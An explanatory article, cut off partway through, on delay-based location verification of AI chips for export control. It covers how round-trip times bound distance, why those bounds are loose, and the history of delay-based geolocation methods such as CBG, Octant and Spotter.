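# Delay-based location verification of AI accelerators

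## What does a delay-based location check try to establish?

Delay-based location verification checks roughly where a computer chip is by timing its reply to a message. A server at a known place sends the message over the internet, the chip replies, and the server measures how long the exchange took. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay sets an upper limit on the distance between the server and the chip. Researchers first developed these methods for ordinary internet hosts and for data held in the cloud. Think tanks and US lawmakers now want to apply them to AI accelerators ("chips" for short), the processors, such as Nvidia's H100 and B200, that companies use to train and run AI models.

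### Why anyone wants to know

The United States began restricting exports of the most advanced chips to China in 2022. According to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025), the aim was to keep a technological lead and limit military uses of AI. Smugglers usually get around the rules by going through a third country. For example, a shell company or distributor in Malaysia imports the chips legally, then someone relabels them and ships them to China, and the shell company vanishes. Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, described this route in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* and said a consignment can range from a handful of chips to 10,000. Moving an export-controlled chip to a place or user outside its authorisation is called diversion.

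*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), calls the existence of chip diversion "indisputable" and its exact volume unknown. AI Frontiers cites an estimate from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) that 100,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024, but the figure could be anywhere from tens of thousands to a million depending on the assumptions. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, traced active smuggling routes through university purchases and Southeast Asian ports. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was no evidence of diversion, but in December 2026 he acknowledged to a Senate committee that smugglers are getting computers with Nvidia chips into China (Faisal 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*).

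The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, is responsible for stopping this. It can vet the paperwork before a sale but sees very little afterwards. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) explain why in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*. Chips pass from Nvidia to server builders, then to a few large distributors, then to many small resellers around the world. Nvidia and the server builders are liable for what a reseller does only if they had "knowledge" of its plans. Following a chip beyond that point would require access to foreign companies' records, and perhaps visits abroad. Congress raised the BIS budget by 23 per cent for fiscal 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*, and the administration has asked for $450 million for 2027. Avellar and Grunewald doubt that this would close the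 gap in oversight.

BIS and other agencies have tools that check one shipment or one building at a time. US authorities have hidden tracking devices in selected consignments, a tactic that Reuters uncovered and Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) discussed. Inspectors can also visit a data centre and read serial numbers, but visits are slow and expensive, and a determined owner can fool the inspectors. In 2026 US prosecutors indicted three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro for allegedly conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald, dummy servers with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers stood in for equipment that had already gone to China, and one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. An inexpensive check that can run over the internet every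 day is appealing by comparison.

### One check, step by step

A trusted server at a known location, called a landmark, does the timing. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* (Brass and Aarne, 2024) was the first detailed study of landmarks for AI chips.

1. The landmark sends the chip a challenge, typically a random number that it has never used before. Because the number is new, nobody can record or prepare the right answer in advance.
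2. The chip signs the challenge with a secret key held in its own hardware and sends the result back. This is attestation: a cryptographic proof that the reply comes from that particular chip, in a known state.
3. The landmark reads the elapsed time between sending and receiving. This is the round-trip time, or RTT. The landmark reads both moments on its own clock, so it does not matter if the chip's clock is wrong or if the owner has tampered with it.
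4. The landmark turns the RTT into a maximum distance: 150 km for every millisecond at the speed of light in vacuum, or about 100 km in ordinary optical fibre.

The landmark repeats the exchange and keeps the fastest result, because network queues and detours can only add to the minimum travel time set by physics. An undated implementation outline with the same title as the IAPS study, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, suggests about twenty measurements in a row. This requires no unusual equipment. IAPS thought the security module already in the H100 could probably handle the signing, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of ways to monitor AI hardware, classes the software-only version as feasible in the near term.

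Each landmark gives a circle on the map, with the landmark at its centre and the chip somewhere inside. The chip has to be inside all the circles, and the area where they overlap is called the feasible region. This region can be the size of a county or a continent, depending on how close the landmarks are to the chip and how directly the traffic travels.

### Three questions that sound alike

How useful a feasible region is depends on what one wanted to know. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, timed a rented B200 whose provider gave its location as Sofia, Bulgaria. In their first round of measurements the tightest circle had a radius of 3,168 km. That was enough to reject Sydney, Mumbai and New York. It was not enough to reject Reykjavik. So "is this chip in India?" had a firm answer, while "is it in Sofia?" had only the answer "it could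 be". (A later round with far more landmarks did much better.)

The most ambitious goal is to locate a chip to within a small region, starting with no idea where it is. This would help to find stolen chips or spot a large undeclared cluster. IAPS estimates that spotting clusters would require precision of a few kilometres, but the precision of delay-based methods ranges from about 10 km to about 1,000 km. These methods also need landmarks on all sides of the chip, wherever it turns out to be. IAPS considers this an open research problem.

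*Is it at its declared site?* This question is easier to answer because the checker has a claim to test. If the declared site lies outside the feasible region, the claim is false. If it lies inside, the claim could be true, but the chip could also be anywhere else in the region. IAPS gives the example of a chip registered in Gdansk, Poland, that is actually in Kaliningrad, the Russian exclave about 100 km away. A feasible region a few hundred kilometres wide covers both cities, so the check would not detect the false claim. The check also requires a list of declared sites that is kept up to date through every resale. No such list exists for AI chips generally, and CSET recommends putting a single body in charge of knowing where each chip should be.

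*Can we rule out that it is in a forbidden country?* One fast reply to one landmark is enough, provided that the circle around that landmark contains no forbidden territory. The checker doesn't need a list of sites or a small region. IAPS gives an example with real network measurements, in which a company puts a chip in a data centre in central Tokyo and the nearest landmark is in Osaka. The one-way time is 4.665 milliseconds (an RTT of about 9.3), so at the speed of light in fibre the chip is at most 933 km from Osaka. No part of China is that close, so the check rules out China without identifying the city the chip is in.

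The example has a smaller margin than it seems to. North Korea falls inside the circle, and IAPS sets it aside because a chip there could hardly reach Osaka so quickly over the country's poor connections, which is a sensible judgement rather than a physical limit. The exclusion of China also depends on using the speed of light in fibre. At the speed of light in vacuum, the same delay allows about 1,400 km, and a circle of that size reaches China. A chip in Brazil would pass with either speed. The difficulty arises only in places like Gdansk and Seoul, where forbidden territory is so close that only a very short delay can rule it out.

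Ruling out a forbidden country is the easiest of these tasks and the one most proposals set. CNAS (2025) recommended software that would let an owner prove that a chip is not in China. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 mentions ensuring that chips "are not in countries of concern". The most important current proposal is the Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025. Congressional leaders agreed in December 2026 to attach it to the annual defence bill, but it is not yet law. The March 2026 version, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), would require a mechanism for verifying whether a chip "has been illegally diverted to destinations of concern". Timing is only one of the permitted methods; Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists facility inspections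 and company declarations as others.

Some proposals go a little further and call for checking whether the chip is still in the country it was sold to. BIS once made one type of authorisation for foreign buyers conditional on being able to verify that chips had not left the destination country, and it named delay-based checks as a possible way to do so, according to rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*. Verifying the country takes little extra effort if it is large and far from its neighbours' data centres, but in Singapore it is a much stricter test than "not in China", since Malaysia is next door.

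### A short delay is an alibi; a long one is nothing

All of these questions depend on the fact that a short RTT proves the chip is near the landmark, but a long RTT does not prove it is far away.

The first half rests on the speed of light. If a signed reply arrives after two milliseconds, the signal cannot have covered more than 300 km each way, whatever the owner has done. The owner can rent a private fibre line to avoid the detours of the public internet, or use radio links, which carry signals faster than fibre, but neither can exceed the speed of light in vacuum. The proof also requires that the landmark is where its operator thinks it is, and that the chip's secret key has not leaked to another device that could answer in its place.

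A long round-trip time (RTT) doesn't establish that a chip is far away, because congestion, indirect routes, a busy server or a deliberate pause can also add delay, and the RTT measures only the total. IAPS found an average RTT of about 356 milliseconds between Seoul and Shanghai and about 349 milliseconds between Seoul and Bratislava, even though Bratislava is about nine times as far from Seoul.

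Alpay and Alpay call round-trip time (RTT) "one-sided evidence" because a dishonest host can add delay but cannot reduce it below the time light needs to make the trip. Proxies and virtual private networks, the standard tools for faking a location online, add delay because they send the message by a longer route. A smuggler with a chip in Shenzhen has no easy way to make it reply to a landmark in Kuala Lumpur as quickly as a nearby chip would.

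A smuggler can also exploit this asymmetry by delaying replies. Suppose the checker puts a landmark in Hong Kong to catch chips in southern China by their quick replies. If the owner holds each reply back for a tenth of a second, the landmark measures a long RTT, which is no evidence either way about whether the chip is in China. A timing check can therefore confirm that a chip is near where it is supposed to be, but it can expose a chip in a forbidden place only if the owner neglects to delay the replies. For this reason, the useful landmarks are the ones close to where chips are supposed to be, and the owner is responsible for obtaining a fast reply.

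AI Frontiers suggests that an owner who delays replies will produce a suspiciously broad feasible region, perhaps the whole globe, and that regulators could treat this as a red flag. They could, but they would be guessing why the reply was slow, because an honest data centre with a bad connection can also produce a broad region.

### What can come out of a check

If the purpose is to rule out a forbidden country, a check has three possible outcomes.

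The chip's location may be *confirmed*, meaning only that at least one RTT was short enough to exclude all forbidden territory. This result applies only to the moment of the check, and it doesn't show who is using the chip. Chips in a Malaysian data centre would pass every time even if a Chinese company were renting computing time on them, and the *Location Verification for AI Chips* outline puts such cases outside the method's scope.

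The result is *inconclusive* when the chip replies, but too slowly to rule out the forbidden country. In IAPS's second case, the Japanese buyer has resold the chip to a company in Shanghai, and the one-way time to Osaka is now 24.24 milliseconds. The circle grows to a radius of 4,848 km and includes China along with most of East Asia. IAPS concludes that China "cannot be ruled out" and that someone should look further. A chip in Tokyo with a sufficiently bad route to Osaka would give the same reading. The outline's remedy is to repeat the measurement over hours or days and to flag a chip only if the slow readings persist. A false alarm occurs when investigators pursue a compliant chip, usually because someone treated an inconclusive result as suspicious.

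Finally, there may be *no reply*. The chip may be switched off, in a crate, or behind a firewall that blocks the landmark's messages, as data-centre firewalls commonly do by default. Or it may be running in a forbidden country with the check disabled. Avellar and Grunewald point out that the method is of little use while chips are in shipping or storage. Investigations described by Transformer found that smuggling typically happens in transit, so a timing check will usually miss the diversion itself. It can show, some weeks later, that a chip which should have come online in Malaysia never did.

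This kind of failure to reply is informative only if someone knows that the chip should be replying. The outline would therefore require owners to report resales and decommissioning, so that innocent failures have a recorded explanation. CSET, like Avellar and Grunewald, would treat unexplained failures and persistently slow replies as leads, to be followed up by inspecting the racks in person or at least by video call.

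## How does a round-trip time limit distance, and why is the limit loose?

Suppose a chip lies a straight-line distance D from the landmark. The challenge travels at least D to reach the chip, and the reply travels at least D to get back. If nothing on the route moves faster than some speed v, the two trips take at least 2D/v. The measured RTT contains both trips plus whatever else took time, so it can't be smaller than that. Rearranging gives the distance limit:

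D ≤ v × RTT / 2

The outbound and return trips can take different times, because traffic often returns by a different route and a spike of delay may hit only one direction. Abdou, Matrawy and van Oorschot (2014), in *Location Verification on the Internet*, therefore regard half an RTT as a poor estimate of the one-way time. The distance limit still holds, because the signal covers at least 2D in total however the time divides between the two directions.

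One-way and round-trip times are easy to confuse. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, Scott Best of the chip company Rambus says a ping takes about 20 milliseconds to cross the United States. The coasts are roughly 4,000 km apart, so this is the one-way time in fibre, and the RTT would be at least 40 milliseconds. IAPS also gives one-way times in its Tokyo and Shanghai examples. Putting a one-way time into the formula above would produce a circle with half the proper radius, which might exclude the country the chip was in.

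### Which speed to use

Light travels about 300,000 km per second in a vacuum, or 150 km for each millisecond of RTT, because the signal travels out and back. In glass it travels about two-thirds as fast. *Disjoint in Name Only* (2026), a study of whether supposedly separate internet routes are really separate, uses 204,000 km per second, or 102 km per millisecond of RTT. IAPS rounds this down to 100, which makes the circle about 2 per cent too small for a limit. The 933 km radius around Osaka should be about 952 km. *Dissecting Latency in the Internet's Fiber Infrastructure* (Bozkurt, Aqeel and colleagues, 2018) reports that speeds in ordinary types of fibre differ by less than 1 per cent. These differences matter only if a border runs close to the edge of the circle.

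The choice between the speed of light in vacuum and in glass matters much more. A distance limit based on the vacuum speed holds against any technology, but one based on the fibre speed holds only if nobody has a path faster than ordinary glass, and at least three kinds of faster path exist.

Hollow-core fibre carries light through a hollow channel instead of solid glass. Tornatore (2026), in *When Less is More*, estimates that it cuts travel time by 30 per cent, which raises the distance limit to about 146 km per millisecond of round-trip time, almost the vacuum figure. Microsoft and Amazon have both committed to the technology. Tornatore argues for upgrading only selected links, because this captures much of the benefit, so a network could contain a few fast links that an outsider has no reason to suspect.

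China is developing hollow-core fibre too. Uko (2026), in *China's hollow-core fiber trial pushes 51.3 Tb/s over 128 miles*, describes a link that carried a signal about 206 km without regenerating it along the way, and says China's progress is largely outside the Western supply chain. A round trip over that distance takes about 2.0 milliseconds in ordinary fibre and 1.4 in hollow-core. A checker who measured the shorter time and assumed ordinary fibre would wrongly conclude that the chip was within about 144 km, an error of about 60 km. TechRadar's *Chinese researchers send world-record bidirectional data transmission over 626 miles* covers a test at about 1,000 km, where the same mistake would produce an error of about 300 km. Such lines are still rare, which reduces the risk somewhat, but a smuggler would need only one. Kendall (2026), in *Ten years to scale hollow-core fiber*, discusses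 a new link from the Hong Kong operator HKT and cites the analysts CRU Group, who think adoption at scale is years away.

Microwave links are an older option. Radio waves travel through air at almost the speed of light in vacuum, and a chain of towers can follow a straighter line than a buried cable. *cISP* (2018) presents a design for an internet provider built this way. Microwave carries far less data than fibre, but a smuggler would only need to relay a challenge and a signature, which are tiny messages.

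The third possibility is a network of satellites that pass messages to one another by laser. *A First Look at Starlink In-Flight Performance* (2025) timed pings between an aircraft and a ground station in Tokyo. The fitted RTT rose from 19 milliseconds near the city to 86 at a distance of 4,900 km. Light in a straight fibre would make that longer round trip in 48 milliseconds, so the measured connection was slower than fibre at that distance. But the radio and laser hops add up to a theoretical RTT of only about 39 milliseconds, which would beat fibre. IAPS points out that a smuggler would also lose time switching the signal from fibre to laser or radio and back.

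IAPS warns, as do Avellar and Grunewald, that an owner could lease "dark fibre" (installed but unused strands) to make a chip look closer than it is. The 102 km conversion still holds, because dark fibre is still glass. But dark fibre avoids detours and queues, so it can defeat the tighter calibrated bounds, which are fitted to past measurements that include those delays.

After trying some real landmark delays, IAPS guessed that the vacuum figure might fail to confirm nearby chips in more than half of cases. A sensible checker would therefore try the vacuum figure first. If the vacuum circle is too large, the checker would judge whether the owner could have a faster line before using the fibre figure.

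### Subtracting the chip's own time

Part of every RTT is the time the chip takes to read and sign the challenge. Suppose the landmark measures an RTT of 12 milliseconds and a typical chip of that model takes 2 milliseconds to produce its reply. It seems natural to count only the other 10 as travel time.

| Time counted as travel | Limit in vacuum | Limit in ordinary fibre |
|---|---|---|
| 12 ms (nothing subtracted) | 1,800 km | 1,200 km |
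| 11.5 ms (0.5 ms subtracted) | 1,725 km | 1,150 km |
| 10 ms (2 ms subtracted) | 1,500 km | 1,000 km |

The subtraction shrinks the circle's radius by a sixth, but it is safe only if no chip can reply in less than 2 milliseconds. If the owner cut the signing time to half a millisecond, perhaps with different software, 11.5 milliseconds would be left for travel, and the chip could be 1,150 km away by fibre. The checker would still subtract 2 milliseconds and place the chip within 1,000 km. Each millisecond wrongly subtracted makes the radius 100 km too small in fibre and 150 km too small in vacuum.

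A checker may therefore subtract only the shortest time in which the chip could produce the reply, not the typical or average time. That minimum depends on how the particular chip signs. If it isn't known, the safe course is to subtract nothing and accept the larger circle.

The same arithmetic applies to any allowance for slow replies. *5G CATS* (2026), a proposal for checking chips over mobile phone networks, sets a time threshold T that 99.9% of honest replies would meet. If the fastest honest reply takes T_min, a cheater who can reply as quickly can spend the remaining T − T_min sending the signal through extra cable. The length of that cable is the spare time multiplied by the speed of light in fibre, halved for the round trip, or about 100 km per millisecond. The paper describes this as an empirical estimate and not a guarantee, because T_min comes from a limited sample and a cheater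 might reply faster.

### Where the rest of the time goes

Most of the looseness comes from delay inflation in the network, which is the excess of a measured RTT over the time light in fibre would need to travel the straight-line distance and back. If an RTT is twice this ideal, the fibre limit is twice the true distance. *D-GATE* (2023), a prototype for restricting where data may be used, provides three examples. It timed replies from a data centre in Paris to three others at known locations.

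| From Paris to | True distance | RTT | Limit in vacuum | Limit in ordinary fibre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a neighbouring data centre | next door | 0.668 ms | 100 km | 67 km |
| Madrid | 1,052 km | 18.5 ms | 2,775 km | 1,850 km |
| Northern Virginia | 6,338 km | 76.6 ms | 11,490 km | 7,660 km |

The fibre limit exceeds the true distance by 76 per cent for Madrid and 21 per cent for Virginia. When the landmark is right next to the target, almost all of the round-trip time is overhead, so even the best-placed landmark can only narrow the target's location to a circle tens of kilometres wide.

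Some of the excess arises because cables don't run straight. On a map of US long-distance fibre, Bozkurt and colleagues found that the conduits (the buried tubes that hold the cables) were a median of 20 per cent longer than the straight line between their ends. The figure was 34 per cent on the backbone of Akamai, a company that delivers web content.

The fibre is also longer than the conduit, usually by at least 5 per cent, because installers leave loops of spare cable for repairs. Even a New York to Chicago link built for high-speed traders, and advertised as the straightest and shortest possible, has 1,328 km of fibre along 1,253 km of ground. Correcting for dispersion can add more delay. Different wavelengths travel at slightly different speeds, which blurs the signal over long distances. A common remedy is to pass the light through spools of special fibre at the amplifiers, which adds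 20 to 25 per cent to the travel time on older standard fibre and about 5 per cent on newer types. Some providers also add fibre to make a link slower. Hibernia put an extra 440 km into its New York to London route so that it could sell a cheaper service to customers who weren't high-speed traders.

Routing can add much more, because internet companies choose routes partly by price and by their agreements with each other. A message may therefore take a long route even when a short cable exists. IAPS traced a message from Moscow to New York that went through St Petersburg, Stockholm and Munich, then back to Stockholm and on to Helsinki before crossing the Atlantic. It travelled about 11,050 km, compared with 7,500 km in a straight line. Even with no other delay, the fibre limit for a landmark in New York would be 3,550 km too large.

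Detours also occur inside a single company's network. *Aspen* (2026) measured round-trip times between twelve North American regions of Google's cloud and found that for 12 of the 66 pairs, relaying through a third region was faster than going direct. Iowa to Las Vegas took 41.7 milliseconds directly and 29.0 milliseconds through Salt Lake City.

Queueing is the delay that changes from one moment to the next. A router that receives more traffic than it can forward holds messages until the line is free. Routers give simple pings low priority, as Alpay and Alpay note, so pings may wait longer than other traffic.

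The last link, between the network and the device, adds much more delay on some connections than on others. A data centre normally has fibre to the building, which adds very little. A chip behind a satellite dish would be much harder to place. *Deciphering Region-Level Signatures from Latency Measurements in LEO Satellite Internet* (2026) found minimum RTTs of 15 to 18 milliseconds in well-served places such as Seattle, and a signal in fibre could reach a device at least 1,500 km away and return in that time. In Ulukhaktok, in the Canadian Arctic, the minimum was 35 to 40 milliseconds, because the signal had to come down to the ground network in distant Seattle.

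Finally, processing along the route adds delay, as does processing in the chip. Bozkurt and colleagues give 10 to 100 microseconds for the more complex devices that convert between electrical and optical signals, and another 15 to 150 microseconds for error correction. A hundred microseconds adds about 10 km to the fibre limit, which is negligible on a route to Virginia but a fair share of the total over a short distance.

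### How much inflation is normal

Measurements over the past decade put typical internet RTTs at three to four times what light in a vacuum would need. *Towards a Speed of Light Internet* (2015) found a median ping speed close to a quarter of the speed of light. Bozkurt and colleagues give a median of 3.1 times the vacuum time, which is about 2.1 times the time in fibre. A distance limit calculated from the speed of light in fibre is therefore typically about double the true distance, and one calculated from the speed in a vacuum is about triple. They also calculated that the factor of 2.1 would fall to 1.3 if US traffic always followed the shortest available conduits. Most of the excess therefore comes from the choice of route and the equipment, with a smaller share from indirect cable paths.

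More recent measurements suggest that the problem persists. Google's Iowa and Las Vegas sites are roughly 1,750 km apart, so the direct RTT in *Aspen* is about 2.4 times the fibre ideal, though this is only one pair, and a bad one. *Matisse* (2025) maps delays between 21 measuring points across the United States. It subtracts the ideal fibre time from the lowest RTT observed, calls the remainder "residual latency", and treats 10 milliseconds as a low threshold for it. A 10-millisecond residual adds about 1,000 km to the radius of the fibre limit.

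The limit is far looser in extreme cases. IAPS's average RTT of 356 milliseconds between Seoul and Shanghai, which are less than 900 km apart, is about forty times the fibre ideal and gives a limit of 35,600 km. No two places on Earth are more than about 20,000 km apart, so this measurement rules out no location. The same is true of any RTT above 200 milliseconds when the limit is calculated with the fibre figure, or above about 133 milliseconds with the vacuum figure.

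Such delays aren't inevitable in the region. Osaka is farther from Shanghai than Seoul is, yet IAPS's own figure for Shanghai to Osaka corresponds to an RTT of only about 48 milliseconds. The Seoul figure probably reflects a very long detour, congestion or both, but an average isn't enough to tell which.

### Why the fastest reply counts

A landmark can separate the fixed delay from the queueing delay by measuring many times and keeping the minimum. Each measured RTT is F + q, where F is the fixed delay on a given route and q ≥ 0 is the queueing delay at that moment. Over many attempts, the queues are likely to be nearly empty at least once, so the lowest RTT approaches F.

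Using the smallest RTT is safe without any statistical assumption, because every RTT gives a valid limit on its own. If the queues never empty, the circle is only larger than it could have been. *BFT-PoLoc* (Sheng, Sevani and colleagues, 2024) relies on this in a scheme for checking the locations of blockchain participants. Each measuring server exchanges many signed pings with the target and keeps the lowest RTT.

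How much using the minimum RTT helps depends on how congested the route is. Bozkurt and colleagues collected thousands of measurements over three and a half months for each of 24 long links on ESnet, a US research network. On the median link, the average RTT was 4.8 per cent above the time light needs to travel the length of the cable, and the minimum RTT was 3.1 per cent above it, because there was hardly any queueing to remove.

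The fixed part F is the delay that every message on the route incurs from crooked cables, spare loops, regular detours and the shortest processing time. Light in fibre could travel the 944 km conduit between Salt Lake City and Phoenix and return in 9.25 milliseconds. Bozkurt and colleagues tested 25 pairs of servers in each direction and took the minimum time for each pair. The fastest pair took 15.1 milliseconds, 63 per cent above the ideal, and spare cable and dispersion spools could not explain an excess that large. The second-fastest pair, whose traffic passed through Los Angeles and San Jose, took 2.8 times the ideal, and the median pair took 4.6 times.

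A landmark in that median pair could send a million more pings and its circle would still be several times too large. A second landmark in the same city, connected to a different network, might immediately give a smaller circle. Waiting can also help when routes change. In *Aspen*, six of the 66 links changed route within ten minutes. The minimum round-trip time over a longer period then reflects the shortest route the traffic used. But if the traffic always takes a long route, a compliant chip can produce inconclusive results indefinitely.

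Almost every route is slower than the ideal, so some methods assume a lower speed in advance and draw a smaller circle. The best-known rule of thumb, from Katz-Bassett, John and colleagues (2006) in *Towards IP geolocation using delay and topology measurements*, is that internet traffic covers geographic distance at 4/9 of the speed of light, or 67 km per millisecond of RTT. However, *Internet Location Verification* (2018) cautions that the actual speed varies with the time of day, the region and the network.

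The rule is still useful for spotting errors. *Empirically Measuring Data Localization in the EU* (2025) used it to check a database's locations for certain servers, and discarded 89 of 522 measurements because the implied speed was above 4/9 of light speed. This use is reasonable because a mistake loses only one data point. But the rule is unsafe as a limit on where a chip can be, because it can fail on fast routes. For the 76.6-millisecond round trip between Paris and Northern Virginia, it gives a maximum distance of about 5,100 km, but the server was 6,338 km away.

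## How did networking research turn delays into locations?

A rule such as "4/9 of the speed of light" applies the same speed to every network. In the early 2000s, networking researchers began measuring how delay grows with distance at each landmark, and used the results to estimate where internet hosts were. Websites wanted these locations to pick a language, choose advertisements, restrict content by country or refuse payments from unexpected places. The researchers assumed that hosts would reply as fast as they could.

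An early method, GeoPing, compared the target's delays with those of landmarks, which are hosts in known places, and returned the location of the closest match. It could only return a landmark's location, however far away the target was. *Constraint-Based Geolocation of Internet Hosts* (Gueye, Ziviani and colleagues, 2004) removed this restriction by locating the target in the overlap of circles around the landmarks. Most later methods are variations on constraint-based geolocation (CBG).

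### From pings to a feasible region

1. The landmarks ping each other. The operator knows where they all are, so every ping gives a pair of numbers, a distance and an RTT.
2. Each landmark plots its pairs and fits a straight line, RTT = m × distance + b. The line must lie on or below every point, and as close to the points as possible.
3. The landmarks ping the target. Each one uses its own line in reverse to get a radius: (RTT − b) / m.
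4. The circles overlap in a feasible region. Its centre is the best guess, and its area shows how precise the answer is.

Among lines with b ≥ 0 and a slope of at least 0.01 milliseconds per kilometre (the fibre limit), step 2 picks the one with the smallest total gap to the points above it. This line reflects the fastest connections that the landmark has seen. An ordinary regression line would run through the middle of the points, so the radius would often be too short.

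The radius from this line is a calibrated bound, which is tighter than the physical bound because it allows for the detours and equipment delays that affect the landmarks' own measurements. The method subtracts a fixed delay, the intercept b, from every RTT. If the target has less overhead than the landmarks, its circle comes out too small, which is the same risk as when subtracting a typical signing time.

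### Three landmarks, with numbers

Take landmarks A, B and C on a flat map. A is 300 km from B and 400 km from C, and B is 500 km from C. They measure RTTs of 6 milliseconds between A and B, 7.5 between A and C, and 9 between B and C. Each landmark has only two points, so its line passes through both, and with these numbers all three lines come out the same:

RTT = 0.015 × distance + 1.5

After the first 1.5 milliseconds, each additional millisecond corresponds to about 67 km instead of 100. (Real landmarks each have dozens of points and their own line.) The landmarks now ping a target somewhere inside the triangle.

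| Landmark | RTT to target | Fibre limit | Calibrated bound | True distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.1 ms | 510 km | 240 km | 200 km |
| B | 5.7 ms | 570 km | 280 km | 241 km |
| C | 6.0 ms | 600 km | 300 km | 268 km |

All three calibrated circles contain the target. They overlap in a region of about 7,200 km², centred about 9 km from the target. The circles from the fibre limit overlap in a region of about 400,000 km², more than fifty times as large.

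Suppose the target has an unusually direct connection to A and replies in 3.3 milliseconds, with nothing else changed. A's line then gives a radius of 120 km, although the target is still 200 km away. The three circles still overlap, but in a region of only about 80 km² that lies more than 80 km from the target. The estimate is therefore wrong, even though it looks ninety times more precise than before. If the RTT to A falls to 3.0 milliseconds, the circles don't overlap at all, which makes the failure visible. The fibre limits for those two RTTs give radii of 330 km and 300 km, and both of those circles still contain the target.

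Gueye and colleagues discussed both kinds of failure. They thought the method was "very unlikely" to produce a plausible-looking region in the wrong place, because each landmark's line is based on its fastest connection to any of dozens of other landmarks.

### The original results

Their test used one set of hosts in Western Europe, measured over ten weeks from December 2002, and another in the United States, measured on one day in January 2003. Each host in turn was the target, and the other hosts in its set were the landmarks.

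| | Western Europe | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Hosts | 42 | 95 |
| Median error | 22 km | 95 km |
| Mean error | 78 km | 182 km |
| Four-fifths of errors below | 134 km | 277 km |
| Regions smaller than 1,000 km² | 65% | 25% |

The region contained the target every time. In 2018, a Stanford class replicated the results of the later journal version, according to Gueye and colleagues.

The main reason for caution about these figures is that every target belonged to the same measurement network as the landmarks, so the landmarks were calibrated on connections much like the target's own. The figures are also more than twenty years old.

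In *Estimation of Internet Node Location by Latency Measurements*, Komosny, Voznak and colleagues (2015) used European machines in PlanetLab, a research network, as landmarks to locate targets outside it. About 15 per cent of attempts failed, either because the estimated region did not contain the target or because the method produced no region. When they chose targets inside PlanetLab, no attempts failed. They also cite Katz-Bassett and colleagues, who found that CBG could not locate 27 of 128 hosts.

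Komosny and colleagues attribute the difference to PlanetLab's better connections. This can't be the whole explanation. A slow connection makes a circle larger, and the failures came from circles that were too small. Some of the outside targets must have had a more direct route to a landmark, or less overhead, than anything in the calibration.

They also tried fixed speeds, including the fibre limit, and had no failures. The fibre limit was almost as accurate as CBG, with a median error of 161 km against 160 km. The comparison used a few dozen targets at most, and it measured the error of the best guess, not the size of the region. But it suggests that calibration can introduce failures without improving the guess.

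### Octant

*Octant* (Wong, Stoyanov and Sirer, 2007) added areas where the target cannot be. Each landmark's calibration points are enclosed by a curve shaped like a rubber band stretched around them. For a given RTT, one side of the curve gives the greatest likely distance and the other side the smallest, so each landmark places the target in a ring instead of a circle. At long RTTs, where there are few calibration points, the outer limit moves back towards the fibre limit.

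Octant also estimates each landmark's fixed overhead. It subtracts the ideal fibre time from each RTT between landmarks and divides the remainder between the two landmarks. In the example above, the remainders are 3 milliseconds between A and B, 3.5 between A and C, and 4 between B and C. The only overheads that add up to all three remainders are 1.25 milliseconds for A, 1.75 for B and 2.25 for C. Octant estimates the target's overhead with a similar calculation and adjusts the landmarks' rings accordingly. It also locates routers along the way and uses them as extra landmarks, which improved accuracy more than any other feature.

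The last change lets Octant handle measurements that contradict each other. CBG requires the target to be inside every circle, so one wrong circle can ruin the estimate. Octant gives each ring a weight that falls steeply as the RTT rises, adds up the weights where rings overlap, and keeps the areas with the highest totals.

Wong and colleagues tested Octant on 51 PlanetLab machines and 53 other public servers, all in North America. On the PlanetLab machines, Octant's median error was 35 km, compared with 143 km for CBG, and its largest error was 278 km. On the other servers, its median error was 40 km, compared with 90 km for CBG. The region Octant estimated contained the target about nine times in ten.

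CBG gave no region for about 30 per cent of the PlanetLab targets when it used all 50 landmarks, and it located more of them with fewer landmarks. Because CBG's bounds are calibrated, each extra landmark adds another chance that a circle will be too small to contain the target. If the bounds were physical limits, an extra landmark could shrink the region but could never make it wrong.

Octant's inner limit is hard to justify for checking chips, because a long RTT doesn't show that a chip is far away. If a nearby chip replied slowly, the ring would move outwards past the chip's true location.

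### Spotter

Laki, Matray and colleagues (2011), in *Spotter*, replaced hard edges with probabilities. They pooled the calibration data from all landmarks instead of fitting each one separately. According to Hága, in *The Network Geography of the Internet*, the distances that go with any given RTT follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Its mean μ and spread σ both depend on the RTT. If landmark i measures an RTT of tᵢ, the probability of a place at distance dᵢ from it is proportional to

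exp( −(dᵢ − μ(tᵢ))² / 2σ(tᵢ)² )

On a map, each delay measurement gives a blurred ring of likely locations around the landmark. Multiplying the probabilities from all the landmarks gives a probability for every place on Earth. No place gets a probability of zero, so a single bad measurement can't rule out every location.

The multiplication is correct only if the landmarks' errors are independent, and they often aren't. If the target has a slow connection, every landmark measures a long RTT and every ring is too large. Combining the rings then gives a wrong location with high confidence.

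In *Complex Geography of the Internet Network*, Kallus, Hága and colleagues (2011) used Spotter to map routers and got a location, correct or not, for 15,339 of 16,065 addresses (95 per cent). An outside evaluation cited by Komosny and colleagues found that Spotter's estimates were in the right country 85 per cent of the time and within 40 km of the true location about 30 per cent of the time.

### Commercial proxies

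The closest precedent for checking the location of chips came from an attempt to study censorship. According to Carnegie Mellon University, Zachary Weinberg, then a doctoral student, was browsing through a virtual private network (VPN) server that its provider advertised as being in Saudi Arabia. A gambling site that should have been blocked there was accessible, and the server turned out to be in Germany.

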